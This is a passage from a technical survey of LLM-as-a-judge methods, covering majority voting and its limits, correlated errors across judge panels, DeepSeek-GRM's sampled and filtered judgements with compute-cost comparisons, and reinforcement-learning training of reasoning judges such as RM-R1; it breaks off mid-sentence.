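A judge's accuracy with one vote does not determine how much voting will help. With enough votes, a judge with p = 0.72 on every comparison would approach 100% accuracy, while one that is always right on 72 of 100 comparisons and always wrong on the other 28 would stay at 72%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) therefore recommends looking at two calls per example. The more often both calls are right or both are wrong, the less a vote among three can add. In two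 settings where the researchers made a third call, voting among three raised accuracy by 3.22 and 4.65 points.

More votes can reduce overall accuracy. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that when a test mixes easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise with the first few votes and then fall. For example, if each of a judge's votes has a 0.9 chance of being correct on 60 comparisons and a 0.4 chance on another 40, the judge gets 70 right on average with one vote and about 72 with three, but the average falls toward 60 as the number of votes keeps growing.

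### How much judges vary between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on that pair, but the rate varied widely between pairs. One judge was unanimous across all 50 runs on eight pairs and the other on ten, while on one pair 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. For pairs with unanimous verdicts, p is close to 0 or 1 and voting does not change the result.

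Yagubyan also found that 11 votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. This measures how quickly the verdict settles, and a settled verdict may still be wrong. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so these judges would probably vary less on ordinary material.

Some newer judges hardly vary when they repeat a judgement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 500 pairs of chatbot answers three times each. Each time, the judge saw the pair in both orders and the two verdicts were combined into one result. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every pair, so a vote over its repeated judgements could not have changed any result. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same result all three times on 94.2% of pairs, and GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent, on 80.7%.

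When a judge's verdicts vary, voting usually helps. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgements more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority vote even beat the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling removed the variation but made the judges less accurate.

### When the majority is wrong

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that if a model is more likely to produce some particular wrong answer than the right one, the accuracy of majority voting on that question approaches zero as the number of votes grows. By the law of large numbers, the vote shares approach the model's own probabilities, so voting eventually returns the model's most likely answer (*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, 2025). *Increasing LLM response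 trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) calls a question's property of having a wrong answer more likely than the right one its deceptiveness, and derives that this alone determines the maximum accuracy of very large ensembles.

Yu and colleagues observed the effect on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to 30 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. On problems 1 and 5, accuracy rose with more solutions, then levelled off. On problem 3, it kept falling because the model gave the wrong answer "2" more often than the right answer "4". Average accuracy over the three problems started to drop after 15 solutions. They ran only five trials per problem, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the theorem predicts the decline.

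In a comparable test with five trials per method, voting over 15 solutions solved problem 3 in one trial, while having the model repeatedly revise its own solution solved it in three. Extra computation can therefore correct some systematic errors if the model uses it to reconsider its work.

Majority voting tolerates more errors in answers than in verdicts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer wins the vote because the wrong votes are split. But if a judge comparing two answers is right 30% of the time, the other 70% of its votes all go to the same wrong answer, so the wrong answer wins.

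### Votes that go wrong together

If one judge keeps making the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to add different judges. This works only if they make different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give the standard formula. Let K judges each have error rate ε, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the share of wrong votes is

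variance = ε(1 − ε) / K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρ · ε(1 − ε), however many judges vote. If ρ is 1, extra judges do nothing. Dividing K by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

For large K, this approaches 1/ρ.

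The formula also applies to repeated votes from a single judge. In the example with 100 comparisons, two votes on the same comparison tend to be both right when it is easy and both wrong when it is misleading. Their correlation is the variance of p across comparisons divided by ε(1 − ε), or 0.0576 / 0.2016 = 0.29. Unlimited votes from this judge are therefore worth only about 3.5 independent votes.

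*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains with infinitely many correlated voters. In its model, each voter's mistakes come partly from a difficulty that all voters share and partly from private noise. If each voter has accuracy a and the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the total variance, then

error in the limit = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are each right 72% of the time, accuracy tops out at 79.5% if ρ is 0.5 and at about 73% if ρ is 0.9.

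In Laddha and colleagues' own experiment, a panel of good judges improved little on the best single judge. They tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges. Given the reference answer, each judge marked solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time over 64,824 judgements. They then formed every possible three-judge panel from the five best judges. The ten panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so the best panel beat Phi-4 by 0.06 points, about half the standard error. Letting the judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own lowered accuracy in every setup.

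Larger models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority of 100 human labels for each question as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

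On pairs from RewardBench, the panel's majority was right 92.7% of the time, but the best single judge was right 95.5%. Kohli estimates that nine equally good judges with independent errors would have reached 99.5%. Adding many more judges hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes by the same measure.

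Han and Kim tested their five current models as judges on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had voted on. They ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and measured each ranking's correlation with the users' ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The five judges' majority vote scored 0.78, while the two best single judges each scored 0.89.

Collecting more verdicts helped some judges and not others. Users had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts, while the users' votes needed at least 50 in eight of them. With up to 100 verdicts each, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to pick the favourite reliably in eight of the 23 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna failed in 16. These verdicts covered different answers from the same two chatbots, so the failures suggest a consistent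 difference between the judge and the users. The judge is not necessarily wrong, since a larger model might detect errors that users miss.

### Selecting answers with a misspecified judge

At best, voting makes an inconsistent judge consistent. A consistent judge can still prefer the wrong things, and the damage then depends on how many answers it chooses from. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

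They replace the language model with linear regression. Each question has a correct number, and a learner trained on noisy data proposes k candidate numbers. The judge has its own idea of the correct number and gives each candidate y the reward

r = −(y − judge's number)²

The procedure then draws one candidate with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring candidates. As T approaches zero, the procedure becomes best-of-N, which always picks the top-scoring candidate. At a very high T, all candidates are almost equally likely to be drawn.

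If the judge's number is close enough to the correct one, more candidates always reduce the error. If it is far off, adding candidates first reduces the error and then increases it, so there is a best number of candidates. For example, suppose the correct number is 10, the learner's candidates average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's number is 12.

| Candidates (k) | Average squared error of the judge's top choice |
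|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | about 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 |

With five candidates, the judge's bias toward high numbers happens to offset the learner's tendency to produce low estimates. With 100 candidates, the judge can select one close to 12, and the result is worse than picking at random.

For high temperatures, Halder and Pehlevan derive an approximate formula. Leaving out its smaller terms,

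error ≈ D² + s² − (C₁/t)(1 − 1/k) + (C₂/t²)(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)

Here s² is the variance of the candidates, D is the gap between their average and the correct number, J is the gap between their average and the judge's number, and t is the temperature divided by 2s². The constants are C₁ = s² + 2DJ and C₂ = C₁ + J². The C₁ term is normally the benefit of selection, and the C₂ term is the harm, which grows with the square of J. When both constants are positive, adding candidates eventually makes the result worse if t is below 3C₂/C₁. There is also a best temperature, at t = 2(1 − 2/k)C₂/C₁, because less strict selection limits how far a bad judge can shift the result.

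With a perfect judge and a temperature near zero, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates cuts the error to a quarter. Under these conditions, extra candidates can help more than extra training data for the learner, though the advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier.

Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions on grade-school mathematics problems. When a general 7-billion-parameter model judged Llama-3-8B's answers, performance was best at a particular number of candidates and a particular temperature. With a reward model built to check mathematical reasoning, the error fell almost continuously as candidates were added. They describe the agreement with the predictions as qualitative. In their model, k is the number of candidate answers, not votes, so having the judge vote many times on each candidate would not remove a turning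 point caused by the judge's systematic error.

### Getting more out of the samples

These limits apply to simple vote counting, which discards a lot of information because a slight preference and a strong one each count as one vote. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probability-weighted average score, as Wang and colleagues did. Kwok and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at computer tasks, one successful and one failed.

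The averaged score picked the successful attempt 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. A judge that reported only its most likely score gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs, and it needed 16 evaluations to match the averaged score with one. Wang and colleagues also found that when the most likely scores from GPT-4o tied, its average score still picked the better answer 72% of the time.

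Averaging mostly reduces the number of samples needed. Kwok and colleagues evaluated one pair of attempts 100 times. With whole-number scores, the right attempt scored higher 12 times, the wrong one never did, and the two tied 88 times. The averaged score, on a finer scale, was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Enough whole-number evaluations would also have given the right result, since every one that didn't tie was right. Kwok and colleagues note that averaging over repeated evaluations reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

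Averaging can sometimes pick the right answer when voting picks the wrong one. Suppose 60% of a judge's rationales end with a probability of 0.45 for the right answer, and 40% end with 0.95. The wrong answer wins the vote by 60 to 40, but the average probability is 0.65, which favours the right answer. The reverse can also happen if the judge is confident when it is wrong.

Changing the prompt between samples can turn some systematic errors into random ones. Han and Kim found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 11% to 22% of cases, depending on the judge. Using both orders can cancel this error, which repeating the question in one order would never reveal. In Yagubyan's experiment, rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

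Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output was right, and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

Changing the prompt does not always help a panel. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels and raised the sampling temperature, but the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli gave all nine judges the same new prompt each time, so the experiment does not test whether giving them different prompts would help.

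Choosing panel members that make different mistakes improves accuracy slightly. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with individually weaker models that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 points.

A trained selector could do more, because some sampled judgements are often correct even when the majority is wrong. If p is 0.3, about ten of 32 sampled judgements are right, and a meta reward model, which learns to score written judgements, could pick out one of those ten. Giving more weight to better judges is much less effective. Kohli tried weights based on the correct labels and a method that estimates each judge's error rates without labels. The best stable result closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. These methods weight each judge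 as a whole, so they cannot identify the comparisons on which a usually weaker judge is right. To do that, a selector has to learn to recognise sound judgements, which requires labelled judgements and another training run.

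## Sampling a smaller judge against using a larger one

The strongest evidence for claim (b), that extra computation can bring a judge level with a larger one, comes from DeepSeek-GRM, a family of generative reward models that DeepSeek introduced in 2025. Its main model has 27 billion parameters. On RewardBench, voting over 32 of its own judgements made this model about as accurate as a judge with 671 billion parameters. When a second model filtered out weak judgements before the vote, eight samples were enough for the best result in the comparison.

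### Principles, critiques and scores

DeepSeek-GRM reads a question and one or more answers. It first writes principles, which are weighted criteria for judging answers to that particular question. It then writes a critique that checks the answers against the principles, and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The published prompt lists four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and instructs the model to add its own. If a user requests a spreadsheet formula, for example, the model might give most weight to whether the formula works.

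DeepSeek calls the method pointwise because every answer gets its own score, even when several answers share a prompt. The same judge can therefore rate one answer, compare two or rank a longer list.

To vote, one samples several judgements and adds up each answer's scores. Here is an invented example with three judgements:

| Judgement | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 6 |
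| Third | 6 | 7 |
| Sum | 21 | 20 |

Counting wins would leave A and B level, with one win each and one tie. Summing the scores puts A ahead because A's win, in the second judgement, was by a wider margin than B's. Summing also makes the scale finer, since 32 judgements can give any total from 32 to 320.

Each judgement can also use different principles, so one sample might focus on accuracy and another on clarity. But DeepSeek observed that the model writes short, fairly fixed principles for simple questions with two answers, and more detailed, flexible ones for complex questions or for four or more answers. The principles may therefore vary less on pairwise benchmarks than on harder ranking tasks.

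### How DeepSeek trained the judge

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, an earlier DeepSeek model writes judgements, and the developers discard those that rank the answers wrongly, along with comparisons that the model gets right every time. They then train the new judge to imitate the remaining 186,000 judgements and about 1.07 million examples of general instruction-following.

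The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. The judge writes its own principles, critique and scores, and a rule checks only the scores. The reward is 1 if the answer known to be better gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. Nobody labels the principles or critiques as good or bad, so the judge learns which ones lead to correct scores only from this reward.

DeepSeek also trained judges with parts of the method removed and averaged their accuracy over four tests: RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. The 27-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 69.9 with a single judgement. After the first stage alone it scored 68.8, so reinforcement learning added 1.1 points. Without the general instruction data, the first-stage model scored 63.3.

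A version that wrote no principles scored 67.5, so writing them, which also uses test-time compute, added 2.4 points. But principles did little to make voting more effective. Eight votes improved on a single judgement by 0.7 points with principles and by 0.5 without them.

The filter is a meta reward model, here a scalar classifier that predicts the probability that a judgement is correct. Only the judgements it rates highest count towards the sums.

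### How much the votes added

These are the results for the 27-billion judge, with two scalar models that DeepSeek trained from the same base model, Google's Gemma-2-27B:

| | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
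| 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise scalar model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |

The single judgement in the first row uses greedy decoding, so the model always writes the most likely next token. Voting requires random sampling, which makes each judgement worse. One sampled judgement scored 67.9 overall, two points below the greedy one.

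The size of the gain therefore depends on the baseline. Using 32 votes added 3.1 points over one random sample but only 1.1 over greedy decoding, because a random sample was two points less accurate than greedy decoding. The 1.1-point figure is fairer, since anyone who wanted a single judgement from this model would use greedy decoding.

Most of that gain came from the first eight votes, which added 0.7 points to the greedy score. The next 24 added only 0.4. This would be expected if voting removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, a pattern that *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) also found when models judged their own answers.

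The benefit also varied by test. Using 32 votes instead of one greedy judgement raised the score by 2.5 points on RewardBench, but by only 0.6 or 0.7 points on each of the other three tests. The comparison with the 671-billion-parameter model used RewardBench, where voting helped most.

The filter contributed more than the votes did. Filtered voting scored 2.9 points above greedy decoding, with 1.1 points from the votes and 1.8 from the filter. On PPE correctness, voting added 0.6 points and the filter added another 2.8. Part of this gain comes from better training, because the filter is a second model trained on its own labelled examples of correct and incorrect judgements. DeepSeek nevertheless writes that the judge with 32 samples and the filter "surpasses much larger GRMs with only inference-time scaling".

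Eight votes raised DeepSeek-GRM by 2.7 points over one random sample, but raised a conventional LLM-as-a-judge by only 0.6. According to DeepSeek's model card, both judges were trained with Self-Principled Critique Tuning, so the gap is not evidence that this training taught DeepSeek-GRM to benefit from sampling. The gap might instead come from the form of the verdict, since a conventional judge only names the better answer and gives no scores to add up.

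### The comparison with larger models

On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0 with a single greedy judgement and 88.5 with 32 votes, which roughly matched the 671-billion-parameter judge. Voting therefore only had to close a small gap, of about two and a half points.

The large judge was built on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already tested V3 as a judge without this training, and V3 scored 87.0 with one judgement. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists scores by category, in which the trained 27-billion-parameter judge was one point ahead of V3 on safety and at most 2.8 points behind in the others. On this benchmark, a well-trained small judge scored nearly as well before any voting as a much larger model without judge training.

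The larger judges also seem to have had less training than the small one. DeepSeek calls its 236-billion-parameter judge a rejective fine-tuning model, the label it uses elsewhere for judges trained without reinforcement learning. If the 671-billion-parameter judge also skipped reinforcement learning, the comparison somewhat understates what a larger model can do with the full training.

A bigger problem is that the small judge voted 32 times while the large one judged once, even though voting also helps large judges. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, six votes raised V3's score on RewardBench from 87.0 to 89.6, above the small judge's 88.5 with 32 votes. The reasoning category improved most, from 84.3 to 89.2, while the score for ordinary chat stayed at 96.9. These tests probably used different prompts from those for DeepSeek-GRM, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence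 that either judge is better.

The DeepSeek results support a limited form of claim (b). On RewardBench, sampling can let a well-trained 27-billion-parameter judge match a single judgement from a model about 25 times its size. The results don't show that the smaller judge would still match the larger model if the larger model also used voting, or that it would match it on tests where voting adds less than a point.

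### A Bradley-Terry model from the same base

The Bradley-Terry model in the table beat the generative judge on both parts of PPE, even when the judge used 32 votes and a filter. On PPE correctness, the Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7, compared with 63.2 for the judge with filtered voting. Without voting, the judge was 6.9 points behind.

This is surprising if one expects written reasoning to help most when answers are objectively right or wrong. DeepSeek acknowledges that its judge does worse on questions that require a lot of reasoning or outside facts, and suggests rule-based checks for these where possible. The judge's principles and critiques may be better suited to open-ended questions, where deciding what matters is a large part of the task.

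The generative judge's overall lead depends heavily on RMB, where it beat the Bradley-Terry model by 11.1 points with a single judgement. On average over the other three tests, it came out ahead only when a trained filter was added. The Bradley-Terry model scored 72.2 on those tests, while the generative judge scored 70.2 with one judgement, 71.4 with 32 votes and 73.6 with the filter.

The pairwise scalar model compares two answers in a single pass. On RewardBench it scored 87.1, more than the generative judge scored with a single judgement and only 1.4 points less than that judge scored with 32 votes. DeepSeek used the same base to build Ankner and colleagues' design, which adds a scalar head to a written critique. It scored 68.7 overall, almost the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

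Another developer's scalar model, also built from Gemma-2-27B, scored higher on RewardBench than DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model. *ReasonGRM* lists this model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, at 93.8, which is 12.1 points above DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model and 3.4 above the generative judge with filtered voting. With the same base model, a different training recipe therefore made a larger difference on this test than 32 filtered judgements did.

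The Skywork model did much worse on RMB. It scored 60.2, close to the 57.9 of DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model and far below the 69.0 of the generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM. The gap was widest on helpfulness. Skywork picked the best of several helpful answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for DeepSeek-GRM. They were almost equal at picking the most harmless answer, at 56.1% and 57.0%. The two scalar models had very different RewardBench scores but were both weak on RMB, which suggests that the generative judge has a real advantage there. It had that advantage with a single judgement, and 32 votes raised its score by only 0.7 points.

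### What 32 judgements cost

Claim (c) requires the small judge to match the large one's accuracy with no more total compute. DeepSeek-V3 has about 25 times as many parameters as Gemma-2-27B (671 billion against 27 billion), but that ratio overstates the difference in compute per token. Gemma-2-27B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. As a result, V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

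Only the parameters in use count towards the computation per token. If all judgements are equally long, the cost of 32 small judgements relative to one large judgement is therefore roughly

(32 × 27) / 37 = 864 / 37 ≈ 23

With 32 judgements, the small judge uses about 23 times as much computation as the large judge does for one. The large judge would have to write 23 times as much text per judgement to use the same amount. Even two votes from the small judge take more computation than one from the large judge (54 against 37). If V3 were a dense model, using all 671 billion parameters for every token, 32 small judgements would still take about 29% more.

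Multiplying the number of judgements by the parameters in use gives a rough common scale for RewardBench:

| Judge | Judgements | Computation (billions of parameters used) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 1 | 27 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no judge training | 1 | 37 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 8 | 216 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no judge training | 6 | 222 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 32 | 864 | 88.5 |
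| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, filtered | 32 | 864 plus the filter | 90.4 |

Six votes from V3 used about as much computation as eight from the small judge and scored 1.9 points more. They scored 1.1 points more than 32 votes from the small judge, with about a quarter of the computation. Filtered voting scored 0.8 points more than V3's six votes, but used about four times as much computation, not counting the filter. The caveat about different prompts applies here too, and V3's judgements may have been longer or shorter than the small judge's.

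A model does roughly as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, so a 27-billion-parameter filter that reads every judgement would about double the total compute. Eight filtered judgements would then take 2 × 8 × 27 = 432, which is much less than 32 votes with the same filter but still nearly 12 times as much as one judgement from V3.

The smaller judge also has to be trained. DeepSeek reports that this took about 35 hours on 128 A100 processors, or roughly 4,500 processor-hours. Training V3 took 2.788 million processor-hours on a newer chip, but DeepSeek trained V3 as a general-purpose model. Someone who can already use V3 does not have to repeat that training to use it as a judge.

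### Why the small judge can still be the practical choice

Memory matters as well as arithmetic, and the small judge needs much less of it. A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters for each token, but it has to keep all of them available because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes available on eight 80-gigabyte processors. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one.

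DeepSeek's own deployment of V3 is far larger. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a minimum unit of 32 processors to read prompts and another of 320 to generate text, and it acknowledges that the recommended deployment could be a burden for small teams. This deployment is designed to serve many users quickly, so V3 can run on fewer processors. Still, a laboratory with confidential data and a single processor could run 32 judgements from the small model but could not run V3.

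Voting over 32 judgements also doesn't have to take 32 times as long as making one. When a model generates text for one user, the processor often spends more time loading parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. If the model generates all 32 judgements in parallel, the processor can use each parameter it loads for all of them, and the model has to read the question and answers only once. The wait is then closer to the time for the longest judgement than to the total for all 32.

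This advantage shrinks on a busy server, where other requests could share the same loaded parameters and each extra vote takes capacity from them. Large-scale training is similar because more answers are always waiting to be scored. There the computation in the table is a better guide to cost, though V3's memory traffic and the communication between its processors also matter. Claim (c) can therefore hold for someone whose own processor would otherwise sit idle, but not for a company that scores millions of answers.

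In its model card, DeepSeek describes the 16-billion- and 27-billion-parameter judges as promising for local use but recommends DeepSeek-V3 for production, citing that model's larger scale and more recent training data.

### Later results

Later papers only partly check DeepSeek's figures, and none repeats the comparison between 32 judgements from the small judge and the 671-billion-parameter judge. *ReasonGRM* lists exactly the scores that DeepSeek published for the 27-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench and RMB and leaves that judge's RM-Bench results blank, which suggests that the paper copied the numbers instead of running the model.

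*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists the smaller, 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM at 76.8 on RewardBench, although DeepSeek had reported 82.9. The same table includes RewardBench 2, which came out after DeepSeek-GRM, so at least some of the table's numbers must come from new runs. A different prompt or way of handling tied scores could explain the six-point gap, but it is more than twice the gain from using 32 votes with the 27-billion-parameter judge. Small differences between judges tested by different groups are therefore hard to interpret.

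Newer models have also surpassed DeepSeek-GRM's score of 90.4 on RewardBench with filtered voting. *Beyond Length Scaling* reports 95.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the V3 series that was not specially trained as a judge. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to reason, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-GRM, at 91.4, in *ReasonGRM*'s comparison.

A small judge can also match a large one through training alone, without sampling extra votes for every judgement. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to choose among candidate programs, giving more weight to training examples that improve the judge's decisions on the kind of candidates it will face in use. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that regularly adds new problems, the small judge matched a leading large model, though this result covers only one narrow task.

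## Training judges to reason with reinforcement learning

A preference label records which of two answers is better, but not why. Training a judge to reason by imitation therefore requires reasoning that someone has already written. With reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning, and a rule checks only whether its verdict matches the label. DeepSeek-GRM's second training stage worked this way, and in 2025 five other groups built judges on the same idea. Most of them also tried extra votes or longer reasoning, so their results allow a comparison between better training and more test-time compute.

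### From a label to a reward

The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes its reasoning, and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as the letter A or B. A program extracts the letter and assigns a reward:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 (in some studies 0) if it does not

Judging then resembles a mathematics problem with a known answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But the rule checks only whether the judge agrees with the label, so the judge is rewarded for repeating an annotator's mistake. Some researchers also object that this reward does not account for the likelihood of the preferences, which Bradley-Terry training maximises.

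Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. One training step works like this:

1. The judge writes G judgements of the same pair of answers, with random sampling. G ranges from 5 to 16 in four of the five studies.
2. The rule gives each judgement a reward r.
3. The algorithm computes each judgement's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
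4. The algorithm makes every token in judgements with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in those with a negative advantage less likely.

Two limits keep the judge from changing too fast. Let q be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. The algorithm maximises the average, over all judgements and tokens, of

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

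The clip function keeps q within its two bounds. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a good judgement by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The KL term penalises drift from the model's starting point, as in RLHF.

Suppose six of eight judgements of a pair are right, and each right judgement earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgement has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each of those has an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

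Training can correct errors that voting makes worse. If a judge is right 30% of the time on a comparison, a group of eight judgements has a 94% chance of containing at least one right verdict, and GRPO makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. If the judge is right only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups contain a right verdict, so learning is much slower.

Since there are only two possible verdicts, some of the rewarded judgements are lucky guesses. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore ranks judgements by the quality of their reasoning as well:

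total = (o + λ · quality) / (1 + λ)

Here o is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. λ is below 1, so a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. When every sampled judgement reaches the right verdict, the judge can learn from the contrast between the best and worst reasoning, which a reward for the verdict alone would not allow.

### Rubrics for chat, solutions for reasoning

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, as judges. The judges first imitated about 8,700 reasoning traces from stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the traces. About a quarter of the drafts reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being shown the correct verdict. The judges then trained with GRPO on another 64,000 pairs.

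The prompt instructs the judge to classify each task as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes a rubric of weighted criteria and compares the answers against it. For mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem and checks both answers against its own solution.

In one published example, two judges compare answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without the imitation stage chose the answer with the longer list, which it described as relevant and comprehensive. The fully trained judge gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and chose the other answer because the longer list included symptoms it considered not typical, such as vision loss. Its choice matched the label, but sickle-cell disease can damage eyesight, so part of its reasoning was wrong and the reward could not detect the error.

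Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to the 32-billion judge:

| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 |
| Plus rubrics | 90.1 |
| Plus sorting tasks into chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| Plus imitation first (the full method) | 91.4 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points. The imitation stage added only 0.6, though it also made training more stable. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses the same two stages to train a judge of stories. The judge first imitates traces for pairs that the teacher models judged consistently. Reinforcement learning then begins with the pairs they judged inconsistently, since it needs only the human label.

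A second experiment comes close to separating the value of reasoning from the value of better training data. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on the same pairs to give a verdict without reasoning. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, this judge scored 77.4, compared with 81.2 for the full method. Another judge, trained first to imitate the reasoning traces and then to give only a verdict, scored 77.8, so the traces helped very little when the judge did not write out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' study lacked this test. The result isn't decisive, though, because the later training on bare verdicts may have erased some of what the judge learned from the traces.

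The advantage of reasoning varied a lot by test. It was 7.1 points on RMB and 3.7 on RM-Bench, but only 0.5 on RewardBench.

### Model size, longer reasoning and a scalar rival

The RM-R1 judges averaged 73.9 over the three tests at 7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion. The relative improvement over the untrained model also grew with size, so training to reason widened the gap between small and large judges across these sizes. Chen and colleagues fit a straight line to this improvement and extend the line to 72 billion parameters, although they measured only three sizes.

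In a test of test-time compute, 14-billion-parameter judges became more accurate as the token limit rose from 512 to 8,192, but each limit had its own separately trained judge. The results therefore show that it helps to train a judge for longer reasoning and then allow it that length, but not how much a single trained judge gains from extra tokens.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, averages 77.5 on the same tests. That is 3.6 points above the 7-billion RM-R1 judge and almost level with the 14-billion one. This is weak evidence that scalar models are better at this size, for two reasons:

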